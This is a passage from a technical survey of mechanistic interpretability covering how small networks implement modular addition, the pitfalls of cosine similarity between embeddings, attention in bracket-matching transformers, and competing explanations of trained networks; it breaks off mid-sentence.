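Take 3 + 5 with $P = 7$ and frequency 1, so that each step is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give

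$$\cos \omega(3+5) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) = 0.623$$

$$\sin \omega(3+5) = (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) = 0.782$$

This is the position of the number 1 on the circle. The table gives the scores for every possible answer at this frequency and at the other two for $P = 7$.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |
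| Frequency 2 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 | −0.901 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0.623 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With any single frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only 0.377 above the runners-up. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 2 increases the lead to 1.6, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other.

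With $P = 113$, the right answer's lead at a single frequency is much smaller. At any frequency, two wrong answers are 1/113 of a turn away from the right one and score 0.998, so a slight error in the computation could put one of them ahead. At frequency 14, these are the answers that are wrong by 8. They score −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules them out. Answers that are wrong by 16 still score high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but they score −0.65 at frequency 52.

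### Evidence from the trained network

The network's weights and activations match this account closely. If the account is right, the table $W_2 W_U$ of each hidden neuron's effect on each answer should consist only of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues approximated the table with those ten waves, and the error was less than 0.55% of the table's magnitude.

Each wave comes with a direction in the space of hidden neurons, and the account also predicts what the neurons should hold along that direction. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

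$$44.6 \cos \omega_{14}a \cos \omega_{14}b - 43.6 \sin \omega_{14}a \sin \omega_{14}b$$

The coefficients are nearly equal and have opposite signs, as the identity for $\cos\omega(a+b)$ requires. For each of the ten directions, a single multiple of $\cos\omega_k(a+b)$ or $\sin\omega_k(a+b)$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. Five waves of the form $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$ explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

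The identities require the network to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, and part of this happens in attention. The query always comes from the equals sign, so one row of the QK table determines each head's scores for the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that this row was close to a single wave. The equals sign pays itself almost no attention, so softmax only divides the weight between $a$ and $b$, and it did so in a nearly linear way. Leaving out the sine terms, the weight on $a$ is about $\tfrac12 + \alpha(x-y)$, where $x = \cos\omega a$ and $y = \cos\omega b$. If the head passes on $x$ from one position and $y$ from the other, its output is

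$$\Big(\tfrac12 + \alpha(x-y)\Big)x + \Big(\tfrac12 - \alpha(x-y)\Big)y = \frac{x+y}{2} + \alpha(x-y)^2$$

The square contains the product $xy$. Two of the heads worked roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads both used frequency 42, but with opposite coefficients, so their weights on $a$ added up to about 1 and together they only passed on both embeddings. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the feed-forward layer.

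In that layer, 433 of the 512 neurons each specialised in a single frequency. For each of these neurons, a polynomial with products of at most two sines or cosines of its frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in its activation.

Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the network and measured its loss, which is near 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1 and 4.7 when it gives all 113 answers the same probability.

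| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 specialised neurons with their polynomials | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the terms for $\cos\omega_k(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega_k(a+b)$ in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the strongest result, since removing 10 of 512 dimensions left the network worse than a uniform guess. The other rows differ very little in absolute terms, but the loss fell when only the predicted terms remained. The simplified version therefore describes what makes the answers right but isn't an exact copy of the network, because it leaves out some noise that slightly lowers the network's confidence.

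Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss, but removing any of the other 51 did not. Four more networks trained from different random starting points each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others lowered it.

The algorithm also helps explain the delayed generalisation. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training, first keeping only the five frequencies and then, on the training pairs, removing only those frequencies. Until about pass 1,400, the network was memorising and hardly used the frequencies. It then relied on them increasingly, long before its performance on new pairs improved. That improvement came suddenly after pass 9,400, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. The test is useful because it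 applies the explanation to versions of the network that were not used to find it, but it depends on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

### Other networks and other numbers of frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found the circles by looking for waves, which could miss other kinds of structure. Schiffman avoided this in his networks for addition modulo 53 by fitting a linear map from each number to the next, within the dimensions that each network needs, as he did for the Markov chain. After grokking, the map's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle in the complex plane, as they do for rotations. Any linear map that returns to its starting point after 53 steps has such eigenvalues, so the informative result is that a linear map fitted well.

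Schiffman also found that the number of frequencies depends on how long training continues. With weight decay left on, the necessary part of the network grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached 26, the maximum for this task. When he turned weight decay off after grokking, the number of frequencies stayed small. Weight decay can favor the more complicated solution because it penalizes squared weights. If one frequency of strength 1 gives the right answer a sufficient lead, the penalty is 1. Two equally useful frequencies of strength ½ give the same lead with a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. More generally, if frequency $k$ has strength $\alpha_k$ and adds $\alpha_k\psi_k$ to the lead, the penalty for a given lead is smallest when each $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $\psi_k$, which uses every frequency.

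An overlap table can't always show that a network uses frequencies. In the table for $P = 7$, the three frequencies together gave every wrong answer the same score. Similarly, embeddings that use all frequencies with equal strength have equal overlaps everywhere off the diagonal. The table then has no bands and looks like that of a network that only keeps the numbers distinct.

Related networks often use waves too. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds them in a recurrent network trained on the same task, and confirms by intervening on the weights that accuracy depends on the waves. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports similar but noisier waves when weights are restricted to two or three values, so the restriction doesn't make the algorithm easier to see. The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its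 architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention use all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

For modular multiplication, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) often finds a bias towards sines or towards cosines, whereas addition typically has a few strong frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other groups, such as the ways of reordering a list, by replacing rotations with matrices that combine in the same way as the group's elements.

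### The feed-forward layer as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its ReLU neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for a simpler design. Their transformers add modulo 59, and each head always gives both numbers a weight of ½, so attention can't multiply anything. These models use a variant of the method called the pizza algorithm.

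With fixed attention, the feed-forward layer receives the average of two points on a circle. For each frequency, this average is

$$\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The average of the two points lies at half the angle of the sum, so the layer has to double the angle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the average is (−0.562, −0.271), at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling this gives 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1.

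To find out how the layer doubles angles, Yip and colleagues described each neuron by two phases. The input phase $\varphi$ determines which angle activates the neuron most, and the output phase determines which answers it promotes. In the model they studied most closely, nearly every neuron worked at one of four frequencies, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. The contribution of one neuron to the score of answer $c$ is then proportional to

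$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)$$

If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be an integral over $\varphi$, and this integral has a simple value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac{2}{3}\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

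To see why, let $\theta = \omega(a+b)/2 + \varphi$. The last cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta - \omega(a+b-c))$, which splits into a $\cos 2\theta$ term and a $\sin 2\theta$ term. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry. The remaining term is $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ times the integral of $\cos\theta\cos 2\theta$ from −90 to 90 degrees, which is 2/3.

A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one per neuron. A neuron's phase sets its rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights sets the width. The approximation quickly becomes accurate as neurons are added. When $a+b$ and $c$ are both 0, the exact value is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785, and 16 give 0.693.

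Yip and colleagues checked the trained layer on every input and found that the sums differed from the integrals by 3% to 5% of the integrals' average size, depending on the frequency. They also derived guaranteed limits on the error from the weights alone. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how much it can differ from the top of each rectangle. These limits were between 48% and 70%, far above the actual errors, because they don't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling. They also cover only the $|x|/2$ part of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, since Yip and colleagues treated the linear half separately.

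The phases are less evenly spaced than "roughly uniform" suggests. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what randomly chosen phases would give. The phases cover the whole circle, but the widths of the rectangles have to make up for some of the uneven spacing.

The integral also leaves out something important. Its result still has to be multiplied by the size of the factor $\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)$ in the average, which is close to 0 when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The scores should therefore become weak for such pairs, but the model's actual logits were closer to Nanda's formula without the factor ($R^2 = 0.98$) than to the formula with it (0.86). Most neurons turned out to respond weakly to a further wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

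$$-\cos\omega(a-b)\,\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

This term favors the right answer when the main term is weakest and counts against it when the main term is strongest, which makes the total more even.

Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching main input and output frequencies in every neuron. In 78 of those, or about half of all the networks, the output phases were also close to twice the input phases at every frequency. Nanda's original model lets attention vary and does some of its multiplication in the attention layer, so the integral doesn't directly explain its feed-forward layer.

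### When cosine similarity misleads

Researchers could compare the embeddings in the modular addition networks with a known solution, but most networks have none, and cosine similarities between embeddings can be misleading in several ways.

Cosine ignores vector length, which affects what the network computes. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0). Both keys have a cosine of 1 with the query, but their scores are 1 and 3, and softmax gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88. A word's frequency in the training data can also distort cosines. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines between words in BERT with human judgements and found that cosine understates the similarity of common words, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

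A direction that all embeddings share makes every pair look similar. The embeddings (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0.9, although the parts that distinguish them, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are at right angles. The shared part may make no difference to the network. If the attention scores are inner products, each token scores 10 with itself and 9 with the other. Without the shared coordinate, the scores are 1 and 0, which softmax turns into the same weights.

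Behrens and colleagues built an extreme case by hand, a counting model without softmax. Each letter's embedding is the sum of its own vector, which is perpendicular to the other letters' vectors, and a long vector common to all letters. With 32 letters, an embedding's inner product is 35 with itself and 34 with any other, so the cosine between any two different letters is 0.97. The model counts perfectly even though its embeddings look badly mixed up by the baselines above, because the bias in its feed-forward layer subtracts the constant part.

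Subtracting the average embedding before computing cosines removes most of a shared direction, but it also distorts the cosines. If $T$ embeddings were originally at right angles to each other and equally long, every cosine between different tokens becomes $-1/(T-1)$. This is about −0.03 for 32 tokens, which hardly matters, but −1 for two tokens.

Some of the cosines may also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a transformer without layer normalisation, we can stretch one coordinate of the residual stream without changing the network's answers, as long as every matrix that writes to that coordinate stretches its output in the same way and every matrix that reads from it undoes the stretch. Unlike a rotation, this can change the overlaps. For example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine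 of 0.8.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that recommend items to users. They found that the penalty used in training determines whether the cosines mean anything. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two embedding matrices, any amount of stretching gives an equally good solution. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions makes the cosine between every pair of different items 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique apart from rotations. This is somewhat reassuring about Nanda's networks, which were trained with strong weight decay. But Steck and colleagues don't show that the unique cosines are the most meaningful ones, and they expect deep networks to have similar problems but don't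 demonstrate it.

In larger language models, a few coordinates can account for most of a cosine. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions in four language models with 768 coordinates each. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine between random words. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, cosines computed without one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original cosines. Setting such coordinates to zero did not have a correspondingly large effect on the models' predictions, so the cosines mostly measured something the models hardly relied on.

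The token embeddings themselves were much less affected. In three of the four models, removing the five largest contributors barely changed the cosines between embeddings, and RoBERTa was the exception. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which made the cosines agree better with human judgements. But the division treats each coordinate separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in a simple residual stream.

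A better remedy in a small model is to compare embeddings using the weights that act on them. For attention, this means using the QK table, and for the feed-forward layer, comparing the rows of $W_E W_1$. Stretching the residual stream changes neither table. In Nanda's network, for example, the sixth frequency in the embeddings adds bands to the overlap table like the other five, but the later weights make little use of it. Someone who looked only at the overlaps would therefore include a circle that plays no significant part in the addition.

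## When equal accuracy hides different algorithms (from 2023)

The modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used different frequencies, but they all added numbers by the same trigonometric method. Starting in 2023, researchers reported networks that solve the same task equally well but differ in more than their frequencies. If accuracy doesn't determine the algorithm, an explanation of one network may not apply to another, and examining a single part of a network may not reveal how that network works.

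### Brackets and the stack-like pattern

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued against interpreting a network one part at a time. They used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A bounded Dyck language also limits the nesting depth. The network reads from left to right and predicts the next bracket. After "[()", the only valid closing bracket is "]", because "[" is the last unclosed bracket.

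A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top is always the next one to close. A transformer could do something similar if each position attended to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen this stack-like pattern in trained networks and worked out weights that produce it, so it was natural to look for it.

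### Why uniform attention can be enough

Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. That should make the second layer as easy to interpret as possible. Their architecture rescales each attention output to a fixed length before adding it to the residual stream.

Suppose an opening bracket contributes $u_o$ to the attention sum, its partner contributes $u_c$, and all the other tokens together contribute $v$. If the sequence contains $\beta$ copies of this matched pair, the rescaled result is

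$$\frac{v + \beta\,(u_o + u_c)}{\lVert v + \beta\,(u_o + u_c)\rVert}$$

Matched pairs don't affect which bracket must close next, so the right answer is the same for every $\beta$. But as $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the direction of $u_o + u_c$, and the information in $v$ about unmatched brackets disappears. A network that works at every length must therefore have $u_o + u_c = 0$.

Each contribution is a value vector multiplied by the exponential of an attention score. For the two to cancel, the value vectors must point in opposite directions, and their lengths $\ell_o$ and $\ell_c$ must make up for any difference between the scores $s_o$ and $s_c$:

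$$s_o - s_c = \ln\frac{\ell_c}{\ell_o}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which bracket is attending. The gap between the two scores must therefore be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. If $q$ and $q'$ are the first-layer outputs for any two such closing brackets, and $o$ and $c$ are those for the pair, this gives the balance condition:

$$(q - q')\,W_Q W_K^\top\,(o - c)^\top = 0$$

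The condition concerns only the gap within each pair. It leaves the network free to divide its attention between different pairs, or between matched and unmatched brackets, in almost any way. Take "[()" with a starting token in front. Let "[" have the value vector $p$, "(" the vector $r$, ")" the vector $-r$, and the starting token a vector of zeros. Uniform attention gives each token a weight of ¼, and the sum is

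$$\tfrac14 p + \tfrac14 r - \tfrac14 r = \tfrac14 p$$

Weights of 0.1 on the starting token, 0.1 on "[" and 0.4 on each of the other two brackets give $0.1p$. After rescaling, the two results are identical, although the second pattern puts 80% of its weight on brackets that don't matter.

Wen and colleagues prove that the balance condition is also sufficient, given suitable weights elsewhere, and that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can handle Dyck sequences of any length. Their construction needs a six-layer feed-forward network after attention, which does much of the computation. If the model normalises after adding to the residual stream, as GPT models do in their account, a similar condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the attention output shrinks towards zero in long sequences. They also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and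 these reached over 99% accuracy.

### What training produces

To test whether training might still favour stack-like solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and a width of 50. The training sequences had fewer than 28 brackets, two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the networks predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns changed with the random starting point and with how the network encoded position.

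The difference between two attention patterns is measured here as the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For one sequence of 16 brackets, the difference between 40 training runs averaged 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns of random numbers. With the restricted first layer, the average fell to 0.24, so repeated runs of a fixed design can agree closely. Even then, changing the learning rate or the form of the first layer's output produced visibly different patterns.

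The disagreement grew with depth. In three-layer networks trained on the same language, the average difference was 0.07 in the first layer and 24 in the third, where random patterns would have given 3.33. A difference can exceed the random value because random patterns spread their weight thinly and so resemble one another, while two rows that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2.

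These networks were equally accurate only on sequences of the length they had trained on. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was far from perfect. Networks that came closer to the balance condition tended to do better there, and a training penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy further. A second set of experiments used sequences that could stop before all the brackets had closed. In those experiments, closeness to balance no longer correlated with accuracy, but the penalty still helped. The balance condition, which combines scores with value vectors, was a better guide to these networks than the attention pattern alone.

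A readable attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that copied its input with over 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which wouldn't help it copy opening ones. The residual connection carries each token to its own output, so the network could copy without using attention.

### One weight matrix at a time

In a separate argument about weights, Wen and colleagues consider a target transformer of $L$ layers and a wider one of $4L$ layers with random weights. They prove that, with high probability, the larger network can be made to approximate the target by setting some of its weights to zero. About half of its layers are enough to imitate the target, and the others, which can be at any depth, can pass their input on almost unchanged.

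For any single matrix in the large network, two different prunings can place it in an idle layer with the same entries, while the other layers compute different functions. Nobody could tell from that matrix alone which function the network computes. The proof concerns specially pruned networks and doesn't show how often training produces such a case. It also doesn't apply to someone who examines all the matrices together.

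This is why the word "myopic" in the title matters. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that aims at a circuit-level understanding of a particular model, and they cite work on induction heads and modular addition as examples.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can also differ in their algorithm as a whole. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary learned attention, and the other had constant attention that gave both numbers the same weight. Both arranged the numbers on circles.

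"The Clock and the Pizza" calls the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm, because it adds two angles and stays on the edge of the circle. The pizza algorithm, which the fixed-attention networks of Yip and colleagues also use, averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For a given answer, the averages of all pairs with that sum lie on a line through the centre. The region closer to that line than to any other answer's line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the average.

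The clock needs to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons provide because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. One way to double the angle is the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

It is exact at 0 degrees and gives 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5 degrees. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this in trained networks. The scores for answer $c$ at one frequency are then

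$$\text{clock: } \cos\omega(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the same one that weakened some scores in Yip and colleagues' account. At frequency 1, it falls to 0.027 when the two numbers differ by 29, so the pizza algorithm needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

Zhong and colleagues defined two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. In a pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In a clock, the response to a change in $a$ depends on $b$, so the two responses usually differ. Distance irrelevance is the average variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by the variation over all pairs. It is low if the score depends mostly on $a-b$.

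| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% right overall and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

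To move between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention $M$ with constant attention $J$, a matrix of ones:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

Most networks with a low attention rate $\alpha$ learned the pizza algorithm, and most with a high rate learned the clock algorithm. The change was fairly sharp and came at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues think width has this effect because it makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, whose weights are still single numbers.

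This account applies only to networks with circular embeddings. The test for circles was passed by 34% of the one-layer transformers and by between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings of the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms those networks used. They also suggest that a network could use the clock algorithm at one frequency and the pizza algorithm at another.

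### One description for both

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas implement the same method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and the answer is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

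For addition modulo 66, a neuron that follows a wave of frequency 11 takes only six different values, one for each remainder after division by 6. It can therefore respond to exact cosets, which are sets of numbers with the same remainder. Because 67 is prime, there are no such sets modulo 67, and a neuron with the same frequency responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, where neighbours differ by 6. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. In their account, the neurons at each frequency raise the scores of one approximate coset that contains the answer, and adding the scores from several frequencies leaves only the answer with a high total.

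They also derive how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies with equal strength, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by 100 raises the number only to eight. In trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The first layer's neurons followed simple waves closely enough that replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across many training settings.

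The weakness of this unification is that networks can satisfy it too easily. Any run of neighbouring points on the circle counts as an approximate coset, so almost any ReLU neuron that follows a single wave is active on one. Networks trained modulo 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which is better evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't give exact cosets.

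Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim, which would be easier to refute. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, with the same phase $\varphi$. Then, with $\theta_a = \omega a$ and $\theta_b = \omega b$,

$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

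All such neurons depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Across all pairs $(a, b)$, these coordinates fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, which form a torus. Neither case matches the clock algorithm, in which the neurons receive only the angle sum.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one frequency group from each model, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the inputs formed the same disc in both models. Neurons in both models were also most active when $a$ was close to $b$, a pattern that had been used to identify the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

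Zhong and colleagues' measurements still need an explanation, since the same kinds of network gave distance irrelevances of 0.17 and 0.85. Zhong and colleagues measured final scores and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons' inputs. Both groups could be right if the learned-attention network evens out most of the dependence on $a-b$ after those inputs. The networks would then share their first steps and differ later, and whether they run the same algorithm would depend partly on how "same algorithm" is defined.

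### Permutations: matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Given two permutations $a$ and $b$, the network must output their product $ab$, which applies $b$ and then $a$. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda mainly studied the 120 permutations of five items.

They argued that the networks replace rotations with a representation $\rho$, which assigns each permutation a matrix that combines as the permutations do. One representation simply assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and others use matrices of up to six rows. In this account, the score of an answer $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of

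$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}$$

The trace is largest when $c = ab$, because the matrices then multiply to the identity. If the matrices are rotations, the trace is $2\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, so the clock is a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found a different mechanism. A small example shows how cosets can do the job. The product $ab$ sends item 1 to place 3 exactly when $b$ sends 1 to some place $j$ and $a$ sends $j$ to 3. Give each place $j$ its own number $g(j)$, and let two ReLU neurons compute the absolute value of

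$$g(\text{the place that } a \text{ sends to } 3) - g(\text{the place to which } b \text{ sends } 1)$$

The result is zero only if $ab$ sends 1 to 3. The neuron's response to $b$ takes only five values, and the 24 permutations that share each value form a coset. Enough neurons of this kind, for other items and places, identify the product without multiplying matrices.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at the weights. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each item goes, and these matrices form a representation. One column of the matrix for $b$ records where $b$ sends 1. A coset neuron's weights therefore belong to a small number of representations, as they would if the network multiplied matrices, so finding representations in the weights doesn't show which account is right. It is more informative to find that a neuron gives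 the same response to every permutation in a coset, and that the layer uses this to compare $a$ with $b$.

According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues, but found coset circuits instead of matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues regard this as a refutation of the claim that networks generally use representations in the way Chughtai and colleagues described. They are not neutral, since their own approximate cosets extend the coset account. But the identical training conditions rule out the simplest explanation for the different results, that the two groups trained different kinds of network.

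### Several explanations of one network

So far the question has been whether two networks share an algorithm. Even a single network can have several explanations that fit. Take this network, whose inputs $u$ and $v$ are 0 or 1 and which answers "yes" if the output is above ½:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$$

The network answers "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, $u$ and $v$, is 1. One explanation is that the first neuron computes "$u$ or $v$", the second computes "$u$ and $v$", and the network answers "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. Another is that the first neuron counts the ones and the second subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1.

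Swapping neuron values between inputs distinguishes the two explanations only by the size of the output. The first neuron can be 0, 1 or 2 and the second 0 or 1, and both explanations predict the right answer for all six combinations. But if we put the first neuron's 2 from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the output is 2, as the counting explanation predicts, whereas the "or" explanation treats 1 and 2 as the same.

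A third explanation is that the network answers "yes" when "or" and "and" have different truth values. This is correct on every real input and fails only if an intervention sets the first neuron to 0 and the second to 1, which no input does. Whether that failure counts against the explanation depends on how much weight one gives to off-distribution activations.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this ambiguity is a general problem. According to Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they found that one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits. This happens whether researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or isolate a circuit first and then interpret it. An explanation can therefore pass a faithfulness test without being the only one that would.

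### Looking for what the networks share

One response is to keep only what recurs across networks. Schiffman looks for an "algorithmic core", a set of directions in the activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task and appears in independently trained models. To find these directions, he records a layer's activations on many inputs, along with the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those activations. He then picks the directions in which the activations vary and to which the outputs are sensitive, and tests them by ablation.

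The cores of his three Markov networks were at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to each other, yet a linear map could turn one core's contents into another's with correlations near 0.99. The dynamics he fitted in each core had eigenvalues that matched the Markov chain's.

These agreements are less surprising than they look, because the chain has only four symbols. If a core holds just the current symbol, it contains four points in three dimensions. A linear map plus a shift can turn any such set into any other, provided the points don't lie in a plane. The eigenvalues would also match for any such set, because they come from the statistics of the sequence. An untrained network that kept the four symbols distinct could therefore pass both tests. The ablations are better evidence because they show that the trained networks use these directions.

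The modular addition networks raise a problem for the idea of a single core. Under weight decay, the necessary part of each network grew, while the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same. The networks had built up redundant copies of the computation. No small sufficient set is then necessary, since others can replace it, so the size of the core depends on whether it is defined by necessity or sufficiency.

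Schiffman also looked for cores in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For subject-verb agreement, he found one direction in each model. Removing it made the models worse at choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are", and reversing it inverted their choice, including in freely generated text. A single direction is a natural way to store the distinction between singular and plural, so finding one in every model is only weak evidence that they share an algorithm. His result on indirect object identification is stronger evidence, because a linear map between two cores, fitted in one family of models, also worked in others.

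### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they approximate the test as follows.

1. Make a variant of each network by changing only components that don't affect the task.
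2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat $n$ times and let $s$ be the number of times the answer is yes, out of $2n$ comparisons.

The score, which they call congruity, is

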